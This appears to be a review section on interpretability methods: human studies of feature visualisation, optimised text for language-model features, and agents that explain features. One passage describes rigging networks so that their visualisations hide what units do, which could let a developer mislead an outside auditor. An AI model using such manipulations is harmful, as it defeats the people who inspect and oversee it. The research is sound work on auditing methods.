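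In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks, and collected more than 130,000 responses. None of the networks, including the larger and newer ones, was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and photographs helped more than synthetic images throughout. Synthetic images worked significantly better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for the ordinary version, as expected from its more usable gradients, but they still helped much less than photographs.

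The group also made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. These photographs still activate the unit more strongly than about 99% of others do, but people's scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Scores with natural reference images also dropped sharply, so people learn little about a unit's more moderate responses even from good examples of its strongest inputs.

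Some of the success in these choice tasks may not come from understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what activates it most. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. They could rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. Differences of a few percentage points between networks are therefore unreliable. The advantage of photographs over synthetic images is more reliable, because Borowski and colleagues also found it when they left out the weakly activating examples.

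### Misleading visualisations

A visualisation can be completely unrelated to what a unit does on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by altering networks on purpose. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The group trained a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualisation, and wired the three into a new unit:

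$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max\big(0,\; F - k(1-E)\big)$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A$ responds to feathers. While someone is computing a visualisation, $E = 0$, so the second term is zero and the optimiser produces a doughnut. The classifier's task is easy because the optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. It was right 99.49% of the time.

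The group gave every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 the visualisation of a different unit, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they made the visualisations of units show the *Mona Lisa*.

A second trick needs no classifier and relies on the fact that visualisations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit that stays at zero until the activation exceeds the highest level reached with a photograph, and then dominates the unit's output. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. A unit that nobody has tampered with could mislead people in the same way if it behaves unusually above the range that photographs produce.

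Both tricks add parts to the network, which an inspector might notice. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a method that leaves the architecture unchanged and barely affects performance. The paper also proposes a way to detect the manipulation, but it needs labelled test images. A company could in principle use these manipulations to hide something from an outside auditor, and Geirhos and colleagues advise against relying on feature visualisation for such audits.

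For ordinary networks, the group devised a check. If a visualisation of the "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In each layer they computed the correlation $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ between the activations for visualisations and for photographs of the same class. They compared it with the correlation between two photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$, and of different classes, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$:

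$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

In roughly the first two thirds of Inception-V1, the result was near zero, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Some of the difference could be harmless. Photographs of one class often share a background, which raises $\rho_{\text{same}}$, and a visualisation that isolates the object would rightly omit it. Differences in fine texture may not matter much either. But the mismatch extended to middle layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, and it is harder to explain why a good picture of a cat would differ there. The published check covers one method and only last-layer units, so it does not show how common the problem is for other methods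 or units.

#### How much can the strongest input reveal?

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a researcher could deduce from a perfect visualisation. Suppose the researcher knows which possible images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, and the value of each response. If the researcher guesses the midpoint of those two values for every other image, the error is at most half the difference between them. The group proved that no other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, even if the researcher knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network.

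The problem already appears with two pixels that can each vary between 0 and 1. Compare these two units:

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad\qquad g(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

Units $f$ and $g$ both respond most to the image $(1, 1)$, with an activation of 1, and least to $(0, 0)$, with an activation of 0. Their visualisations are therefore identical, even though the image $(1, 0)$ gives an activation of 0.9 in $f$ and 0.1 in $g$.

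This example depends on the limits placed on the images. If the researcher fixes the contrast instead, as in the experiments on neurons, the best image for a linear unit is a scaled copy of its weights, and that image and the unit's response are together enough to determine the whole unit. This is not true of nonlinear units in general. The proof concerns guarantees, though, and a method can be useful without one. People's scores in the easier tests show that the images carry some information about real units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always alongside photographs and other methods.

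### Images closer to photographs

Another response is to improve the images. Fel and colleagues found that for a vision transformer, Olah's method produces images with far more energy in fine patterns than photographs have. Their method, MACO, also treats the image as a sum of waves, but fixes the strength of each wave at its average in a large collection of photographs. The optimiser can change only the phases, which determine where the light and dark parts of each wave fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases, so the optimiser can still control what the image shows.

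The group tested the images on 174 people with a version of the occlusion task, using output units from three networks. People predicted the unit's behaviour better with MACO's images than with Olah's, which were not significantly better than no images. Other networks also recognised the intended class more often in MACO's images. For one vision transformer's classes, a small ConvNeXt was right for 96% of MACO's images and 52% of Olah's. The study did not compare MACO with photographs, so it does not overturn the earlier finding that photographs are more helpful.

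More natural images also tend to activate the unit less. MACO normally crops the image at random and adds noise during the search. Removing these steps, along with a mask that hides unimportant areas, raised the average activation from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the images look less like photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a visualisation may have to depart from natural statistics to show a fault in the network.

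*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximising the chosen unit's activation. It takes a set of real images, such as the patches of photographs that activate the unit most, and records the activations they produce in several earlier layers. It then optimises an image to produce a similar distribution of activations. Suppose that one filter detects eyes, and that the real images activate it strongly in two places. An image covered in eyes would activate the filter everywhere, so it would be a poor match. The method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit, which helps to keep out irrelevant content such as the grass behind a bird.

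The group's user study found these images easier to understand than those of earlier methods. They should also do well on Geirhos and colleagues' check, but this would be weak evidence because the method directly optimises for similar activations in some of the layers that the check examines. The method also depends on the choice of real images, so if a unit responds to something that these images lack, the visualisation will probably leave it out too.

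Part of the trouble may also be the choice of unit. One artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and no single image can represent them all, so researchers have begun to visualise sparse autoencoder latents instead. *SALVE* (2025) does this with ordinary activation maximisation and hand-written penalties, though Zhou and colleagues warn that such penalties can introduce their own biases.

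Colin and colleagues tested how well people understand such latents in six vision transformers. They showed people a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly activated the latent, and maps of where it was active in each photograph. People then either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the latent to be active or described the latent in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median clicking score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of the same size.

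So people can learn a good deal about many of these features. The study doesn't show how much the synthetic image contributed, because everyone saw it together with the photographs and maps. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score of the six models. Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas had higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. That correlation comes from only six networks, but it makes sense that a feature active across half the picture is harder to identify.

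### Compared with the tests on neurons

These studies chose their units more fairly than most of the closed-loop experiments did. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues drew units at random within randomly chosen layers. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between random units and ones picked for their clear visualisations. Walker and colleagues, by contrast, tested only neurons that responded reliably and that their model predicted well. The studies of artificial networks also used strongly activating photographs as a demanding comparison, and they asked participants to judge photographs they had not yet seen.

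However, the choice tasks lacked one of the most useful controls from neuroscience. Willeke and colleagues showed neurons the images computed for other neurons. An equivalent test would show people another unit's visualisation and check whether they still do better than with no image. If they did, some of the benefit would come from features that many units share. Colin and colleagues included a similar control for the written descriptions. They measured how well descriptions match the images of other features, and found an average match of 0.19, compared with medians of 0.25 to 0.27 for the right feature.

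Most of the tests also did not take the size of the response into account. Experimenters test encoding models on responses across a neuron's whole range, whereas participants mostly chose between two extremes, which requires much less knowledge of the unit. In a closer equivalent, participants would rank ten photographs from across the unit's range, and experimenters would correlate the rankings with the activations.

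## Can text be written by optimisation to drive a feature in a language model?

Optimisation can produce text that strongly activates a chosen feature of a language model, even though words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

The gradient still exists, but it applies to each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers that the model looks up and uses to represent the token in all later calculations. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that an embedding is a single number $e$ and that the activation is

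$$f(e) = 4e - 2e^2$$

The prompt contains a token with embedding $e = 0$, and the only other tokens in the vocabulary have embeddings 0.5 and 2. The gradient at 0 is 4, so increasing $e$ should increase the feature's activation. But a small step moves $e$ to 0.1, which is not the embedding of any token, and rounding to the nearest token moves it back to 0.

The program could also let the embedding move freely and round it to the nearest token only at the end. Earlier researchers tried this, but Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* that the nearest token can produce a low activation.

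### Sparse autoencoder latents as targets

As in vision, much recent work on text optimises for sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents instead of single artificial neurons. A language model seems to represent far more features than it has neurons, so the features lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It converts the list $h$ of a language model's activations, at one layer and one token, into a much longer list $z$ of latent activations, and then reconstructs $h$ from $z$. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two steps in roughly this form:

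$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

Training leaves the language model as it is. It adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ so that $\hat h$ stays close to $h$ while nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero. The function $\sigma$ sets weak activations to zero. According to *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses a learned threshold for this purpose. If $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_e$ and $\theta_i$ is the threshold, then

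$$z_i = \begin{cases} w_i \cdot h + b_i & \text{if this sum exceeds } \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An inactive latent has a gradient of zero, so a search has no direction to follow. A program can avoid this by maximising the sum $w_i \cdot h + b_i$ instead of the activation. The latent's activation also differs from token to token, so the experimenter has to choose whether to maximise its value at the last token, its highest value anywhere in the text or its average.

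Ideally each latent represents one concept, so a single text can illustrate it. Latents are also a practical choice because, for many of them, the website Neuronpedia publishes the passages from a large corpus that activate them most. Researchers can compare their own texts with these passages.

### Swapping one token at a time

The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to decide which real tokens to try. It was developed to find prompts that make language models produce objectionable text.

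GCG represents each token in the prompt as a *one-hot* list, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the chosen token is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this list by the matrix of embeddings gives the same result as looking the embedding up, but unlike a lookup, a multiplication has a gradient. If $E_j$ is the embedding of token $j$, the gradient for entry $j$ is $\nabla_e f \cdot E_j$. The estimated gain from replacing token $i$ with token $j$ is therefore

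$$\Delta_{i \to j} = \nabla_e f \cdot (E_j - E_i)$$

A single backward pass gives these estimates for every token at every position. With a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 250,000, that covers 2.5 million swaps, far too many to test one by one.

The estimate assumes that the activation changes at a constant rate from one embedding to the other. In the example, it predicts gains of 2 for the token at 0.5 and 8 for the token at 2, but the actual gains are 1.5 and 0. The program therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist, for instance the best 512 tokens at each position. It draws a few dozen swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting prompt, keeps the best one and starts again.

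Nothing in this procedure favours readable text. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes the usual result as gibberish that mixes languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments.

### Trading activation against fluency

Thompson and colleagues' method, *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization* (EPO), adds a penalty for improbable text. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, it maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t), \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

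Here $p$ is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it, and $C$ is the mean *cross-entropy*. A cross-entropy of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token, and 6 to about 0.25%.

The weight $\lambda$ determines which prompt scores higher. Suppose prompt A has an activation of 8 and a cross-entropy of 6, while prompt B has an activation of 5 and a cross-entropy of 3. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores 5 and B scores 3.5. With $\lambda = 2$, A scores −4 and B scores −1.

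The best value of $\lambda$ varies by feature, so EPO uses several at once. It keeps eight prompts, one for each of eight values between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token, then picks the best of all 256 variants for each $\lambda$. The resulting prompts range from fairly readable text with moderate activation to gibberish with high activation. Every 30 rounds, EPO discards all but one prompt and rebuilds the population from it, which helps the search escape dead ends. A run of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

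Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, using neurons and random directions as targets, not SAE latents. One of the neurons responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Using EPO, they found that the neuron also responded strongly to the misspelling "exmaple" and to doubled phrases such as "ie for example", which hardly ever occur in ordinary text.

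The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs on this neuron from different random prompts, so the outcome depended heavily on chance. The optimised prompts also show only what activates the neuron most strongly, because many unrelated texts produced activations of up to 5.

### Changing several tokens together

A search that swaps one token at a time can get stuck even when a better text is only a few tokens away. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) therefore used a second language model in *ContextBench* to change several tokens together.

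Two versions of EPO use another language model to write some of the text. In *EPO-Assist*, GPT-4o receives EPO's current prompts every 50 rounds and writes new ones that follow the same apparent pattern, which EPO then improves further. In *EPO-Inpainting*, the program pauses every 15 rounds and keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, plus a random quarter of the rest. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, then rewrites the remaining tokens.

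The benchmark contains 205 latents from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The group chose them by hand to vary in how common they are, how many words they respond to, and whether they are active on a single token or throughout a passage. They left out latents active on more than 2% or fewer than 0.001% of tokens. Each method's score for a latent was the latent's highest activation among the method's texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The table gives the share of the 102 Gemma latents on which each method scored highest.

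| Method | Beat the strongest corpus examples | Beat standard EPO |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 57% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 60% |
| GCG | 69% | 6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17% | 3% |

All three versions of EPO nearly always beat the corpus. The advantage of the two new versions over standard EPO is much less certain. The 95% interval for EPO-Inpainting's win rate runs from 50.5% to 69.6%, and EPO-Assist's interval includes 50%. GCG did badly mainly because few of its texts were fluent enough to count.

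GPT-4o working alone had the corpus examples and Neuronpedia's description of the latent, but no gradient. In one case the description was misleading, because the latent responded mostly to the number "1". The EPO methods found this, but GPT-4o did not.

Graham and colleagues also report that EPO-Inpainting's texts reached 3.79 times the corpus maximum on average. This figure is less reliable than the win rates, because one corpus example scored 35 times the supposed corpus maximum on the same scale. An error in the maximum would distort the average but would not change which method won. EPO-Inpainting beat the corpus examples for only half of the latents when the group maximised average activation over the whole text instead of the peak.

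The fluency limit was loose. Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token passages of ordinary text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, measured with Pythia, and that few exceed 6. Graham and colleagues chose the range from 3 to 9 to match human writing, and five people's ratings of fluency agreed closely with cross-entropy. That agreement shows only that text with lower cross-entropy tends to be more fluent, not that text with a value of 8 reads naturally.

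A text can also satisfy the objective without making sense. In another benchmark task, EPO rewrote a sentence in a story about a politician's healthcare plan so that the model would predict "rash" as the description of the plan. The new sentence was a jumble of words, including "shingles" and "fever", that made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. When the objective is to activate a latent, such shortcuts can be informative, because a latent that responds strongly to a jumble of related words may be responding to the words themselves and not to what a sentence means.

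### Why the searches get stuck

Cardoso and colleagues examined these failures on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, starting with GCG's gradient estimates. Among the shortlisted swaps that raised the activation, those with the best estimates were hardly more common than the others, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The estimates also undervalued some helpful tokens, many of which were punctuation and formatting.

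Starting from text written by a language model worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Even runs from the same prompt ended with activations that typically differed by a fifth of the corpus maximum, because each run draws its swaps at random.

A method called BEAST uses a form of *beam search*, which does not need gradients. It builds texts from left to right, adding tokens to which the language model assigns a high probability and keeping the partial texts with the highest activations. Its weakness is that it can only add tokens to the end. If a latent responds to a single word and the experimenter measures its activation at the last token, BEAST will tend to repeat that word, even though better words before it might have raised the activation further.

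GCG did better in the early layers and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones, so Cardoso and colleagues combined them in their method, ADAPT. It starts with a beam search that can also insert tokens in the middle of the text, then improves the best results by swapping tokens. In about half of the rounds, the replacement tokens come from the gradient's shortlist, and in the other half they come from tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. ADAPT develops three groups of prompts separately so that minor variations of one early success don't crowd out everything else. The penalty for improbable text starts low and increases during the run.

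The group measured success against the corpus in two ways. The *activation ratio* is the text's activation divided by that of the strongest corpus example. The *activation rank* is the place the text would take among the 15 strongest examples. If the top examples have activations of 10, 9 and 8, a text that reaches 8.5 has a ratio of 0.85 and a rank of 3. With these measures, researchers can tell when every method has failed on a latent, which they would miss if they only compared the methods with each other.

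ADAPT produced a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of the latents, than EPO for 78.6% and than BEAST for 84.0%. GCG beat EPO for 63.2% of the latents, although EPO had beaten GCG for 92.4% in ContextBench. The results probably differ mainly because Cardoso and colleagues did not take fluency into account when they compared activations. They also gave GCG six independent attempts at each latent, while EPO's six prompts tend to become variants of one another.

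Their results cast some doubt on the need for fluency. Adding a strong fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations, and a moderate one did not make the texts easier to interpret. Three people rated texts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern matching the corpus examples). ADAPT's texts received the highest ratings. For GCG's texts, the ratings had a correlation of 0.645 with the activation ratio.

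The raters had an easier task than the participants in the vision studies, who had to predict which new photograph would activate a unit. The raters saw an explanation of the latent and its strongest corpus examples, so they only had to recognise a pattern they already knew. One of the three raters also co-wrote the study. The ratings show that a successful search usually produces text with the right pattern, but not that someone could discover the pattern from that text alone.

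### A model trained to write the texts

All of these tests on latents used models that are small by current standards. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B. They trained a copy of the model to write a text for any direction they gave it, which avoided running a new search for every latent.

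They add the direction $v$ to the copy's activations at a placeholder token near the start of its processing, and the copy then writes a text. It first learns from millions of directions paired with texts that activate them. In a second stage, it writes eight texts for each direction, and the original model reads them. The reward for a text is

$$s = \max_t\, \cos(v, h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the original model's list of activations at token $t$, and the cosine is 1 when $h_t$ points exactly along $v$. This second stage produced about 4.9 million texts. The reward doesn't mention fluency, but for directions taken from real passages, another language model found the texts slightly more probable than the passages themselves.

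De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested the trained writer on 512 latents from an SAE that they had not used in training. When the writer produced eight texts per latent, at least one activated the latent in 89% of cases. In 31% of cases, the best text activated the latent more strongly than any example in a corpus of 10 million tokens. For 6.5% of the latents, none of 64 texts worked. Failures were common among rare latents and among those that respond to a position in a list or table. A language model that had seen corpus examples could write texts that activated some of the latents the writer missed.

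The group also ran GCG and EPO on this model, where both did worse than the corpus search. GCG beat the best corpus passage for only 20% of 64 targets, and EPO for 12%. Per target, GCG used 82 times and EPO 280 times as much computing time as the trained writer needed for 64 texts, though this comparison leaves out the time spent training the writer. The targets were also complete lists of 5,120 activations recorded from real passages, rather than latents, and matching a whole list is harder than raising one latent. The result is therefore a warning about token swapping in large models, but it does not show how well GCG or EPO would drive a large model's latents.

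*SAEExplainer* (2026) covers models up to Gemma 2 27B, but it uses a language model to write the text from a description of the latent, to test that description.

### Synthesis or a corpus search?

For a whole collection of latents, a corpus search takes much less compute than optimisation, because one pass through the corpus finds the strongest examples for every latent, whereas optimisation has to start again for each. ADAPT takes roughly 80 seconds per latent, so running it on the 16,384 latents in one of Gemma Scope's SAEs would occupy a graphics card for about 15 days. Optimisation takes less compute for a few latents, or for a new target that no existing search covers. A trained writer falls in between, because its training takes a lot of compute but each further text takes little.

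A corpus contains only what people have written. In one ContextBench example, the corpus passages suggested that a latent responds to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods got higher activations with famous people from the past. Optimisation can also target combinations that are rare in any corpus. Cardoso and colleagues maximised two latents together, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and the resulting text contained "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark.

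The size of this advantage depends on the corpus. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that for activations recorded from text, each doubling of the corpus raised the best passage's cosine by about 0.025, up to 0.572 at 10 million tokens. The trained writer reached 0.822 with eight texts. If the trend continued, a corpus search would need ten more doublings, to about 10 billion tokens, to match this. Thompson and colleagues used a larger corpus, of 100 million tokens, for random directions in Pythia. EPO reached higher activations than the corpus passages when fluency was not limited, but among texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus passages reached slightly higher activations.

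Cardoso and colleagues also argue, as supporters of feature visualisation did for images, that optimisation can separate features that occur together in the corpus. If a latent responds to French and its strongest corpus examples are all French recipes, an optimised text need not mention food. But a language model used to make the text fluent may reintroduce food words, because it gives higher probability to words that usually appear together. Image priors have a similar effect on optimised images.

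A researcher can check which words affect the activation by replacing them. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 alternatives for each token in an optimised prompt and recorded how far the activation fell. The same test works on a corpus passage, so separating correlated features doesn't strictly require optimised text.

Optimised text may also put the model into an unusual state. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that such prompts consist of tokens that are rare in ordinary text, and that a simple classifier can use the model's internal activations to distinguish them from natural prompts. A latent's response to optimised prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how the latent responds to ordinary text.

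Corpus examples still work better than the trained writer's texts for describing a latent. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model write descriptions from each kind of text and tested whether the descriptions could identify new passages that activate the latent. Descriptions based on corpus examples identified 71% of these passages, compared with 38% for those based on the writer's texts. The latter led to fewer false identifications, so they were accurate but too narrow. The writer's texts were less varied than the corpus examples, which probably explains part of the gap, but selecting more varied texts did not close it. Similarly, in vision networks, photographs helped people more than synthetic images did.

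## Can a predictor of a feature's activity stand in for the network?

Anyone with a network's weights can run the network to see exactly how a feature responds to an input. Neuroscientists can't do this with a brain, so they fit encoding models instead. A fitted predictor of an artificial feature therefore needs a different justification.

A researcher might use a predictor in place of the network to save compute, for instance when screening billions of passages for a single feature. The predictor would then have to be much smaller than the part of the network that computes the feature. Outsiders might also use a predictor if the developer keeps the network's internals closed, but they could fit one only if the developer released the feature's activations for a sample of inputs.

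A predictor can also be useful because people can read it. For example, the explanation "words for animals" is a predictor because it implies which texts should and should not activate a feature.

### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned this idea into a score. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure. The group ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, along with the activations. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. A language model acting as a *simulator* then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of an evaluation text. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and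 the simulated ones $s_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron responds to cats and mice but not to other animals. Its activations for the five words of "The kitten chased a mouse" are 0, 8, 1, 0 and 6. Given the explanation "words for cats", the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which has a correlation of 0.75 with the actual activations. Given "words for animals", it predicts 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, and the correlation is 0.98.

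Suppose the test also includes the sentence "The horse ignored a dog", which does not activate the neuron. Given the explanation "words for animals", the simulator wrongly predicts 10 for both "horse" and "dog", and the correlation over all ten words falls to 0.58. "Words for cats" now scores higher, at 0.77. So the ranking of two explanations can depend on whether the test includes texts that don't activate the neuron.

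Most of the real explanations scored poorly. OpenAI's article of the same title reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147 on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

The neurons themselves may be part of the problem, because a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no good short explanation. Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that are easier to explain. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and simulated activations from the explanation. They then held those activations fixed and used the gradient to adjust the direction so that it correlated better with them. After repeating these steps, they reached an average correlation of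 0.718 in layer 10. Later researchers turned to SAE latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) mentions that one group used a similar approach to explain latents of Anthropic's Claude.

Neuroscientists test encoding models in the same way, by correlating predicted with actual responses. But an artificial neuron has no noise, so a perfect predictor would score 1. Any shortfall comes from the explanation or the simulator, which means a poor simulator can lower the score of a good explanation. Unlike an explanation, which has to fit into a phrase, an encoding model can also represent preferences that nobody has a word for.

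Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC, which researchers have applied to units in both brains and artificial networks. It works on anything that turns a text into a number. A language model summarises the short phrases that produce the highest numbers and writes new text from the summary. The method then checks whether the new text also produces high numbers. In tests on artificial modules with known descriptions, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions, though Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the choice of phrases made the task too easy. Its explanations of brain voxels scored much lower than those for features in the early layers of BERT, an older language model, but about the same as those for BERT's middle layers.

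#### Putting the predictions into the network

Bills and colleagues also tested substitution in the literal sense. They replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones, let the network continue, and measured how much its output changed. For comparison, they fixed the neuron at its average activation. If $D_{\text{sim}}$ and $D_{\text{mean}}$ are the average changes in the network's output, the score is

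$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{sim}}}{D_{\text{mean}}}$$

If the simulated activations change the output by 0.02 and the fixed average changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 would mean the simulated activations could replace the neuron's real ones without changing the output.

This test takes a lot of computation, so the group mostly used the correlation, which they considered a reasonable proxy. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later checked whether the neurons respond to all texts about the stated concept and no others, and whether they carry that concept's effect on the output. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

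### Why the strongest examples mislead

Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote better explanations from strongly activating texts than from random ones. But *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that the texts that most strongly activate a latent are often so similar that the language model describes their shared wording instead of a broader concept.

Weaker activations are harder to interpret but still carry some meaning. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people saw several texts that activated a latent and one that did not, and had to pick out the one that did not. They were right 78% of the time when the activating texts came from the top tenth of the latent's range. Accuracy was up to 20% lower in the bottom tenth, but still above chance. The drop was steeper in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments with photographs.

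*DECODE* (2026) therefore takes five examples from each quarter of a latent's activation range. It also checks whether an explanation can separate activating texts from random non-activating ones, because activating examples alone can't show that an explanation is specific. But random texts are an easy test. If a latent responds only to cats, the explanation "words for animals" correctly excludes a tax form, and is wrong only on texts about other animals, such as dogs. To catch such errors, an experimenter has to write texts that come close to activating the latent.

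### Agents that test their own explanations

An *agent* here is a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next. It proposes an explanation, creates inputs to test it, reads the activations, and revises the explanation. In this closed loop, a verbal hypothesis replaces the encoding model and the agent's judgement replaces the gradient. Bills and colleagues had already tried a simple version, in which GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing their activations. This raised the explanations' scores.

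#### MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent for studying vision networks that uses GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. MAIA can look up the 15 photographs that activate a unit most, generate new pictures from a description, and edit existing ones. If a unit seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can test a bow tie on a dog and on a child, or replace the bow tie with a plain shirt.

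The group tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks. They compared its explanations with those of human experts who used the same tools, and with those of MILAN, a method that describes the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, without running any experiments. For each unit, a language model turned each explanation into seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated pictures. The group pooled all 42 prompts, and another language model used each explanation to choose the seven most likely to activate the unit and the seven least likely to.

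Pooling helps expose incomplete explanations. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but an explanation mentions only trains, the language model may choose a dog picture as one that shouldn't activate the unit. MAIA's explanations predicted activations better than MILAN's and often about as well as the experts'.

The group also built 85 artificial units with known preferences. In paired comparisons, judges thought MAIA's explanation matched the known preference better than MILAN's in 73% of cases, and better than the human expert's in 53%.

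A further experiment suggests that testing a unit reveals something its strongest photographs don't. Shaham and colleagues used a network trained on pictures in which each dog breed usually appeared against one kind of background. MAIA examined 50 units and kept the 22 it classified as responding to the breed whatever the background. When the backgrounds were different, a classifier using only these 22 units had an accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 73.1% for the original network. Choosing units from descriptions of their strongest photographs gave an accuracy of 78.6% with MILAN and 69.0% with GPT-4V.

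MAIA sometimes looked for confirmation of its first idea or drew conclusions from too few images, and Shaham and colleagues say it still needs human supervision. Its image tools also made mistakes. For example, the generator might draw a flag when asked for a flagpole without one, and MAIA would then attribute the unit's response to a bare flagpole.

Cost is another limit. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports costs of about $65 for describing 100 units of one vision network and $116 for 100 units of another, including repeat runs for units that got no description the first time. At those prices, describing a dictionary of 16,384 latents would cost roughly $11,000 to $19,000. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for a whole dictionary but affordable once a researcher has narrowed the dictionary down to a handful of latents.

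#### Agents for language-model features

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to features of three language models. Its agent, which uses GPT-5, starts with several explanations based on the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly. It writes test sentences for each explanation, measures the feature's activation on them, and accepts, refines or rejects the explanation. The agent can accept more than one explanation for a feature, which suits features that respond to several things.

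The group used two scores. *Generative accuracy* is the share of sentences, written from the explanation alone, that activate the feature more than half as strongly as its strongest corpus example. *Predictive accuracy* is the correlation between simulated and real activations on new texts. Compared with explanations written in a single pass, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, averaged over the 12 layers tested, but raised predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71.

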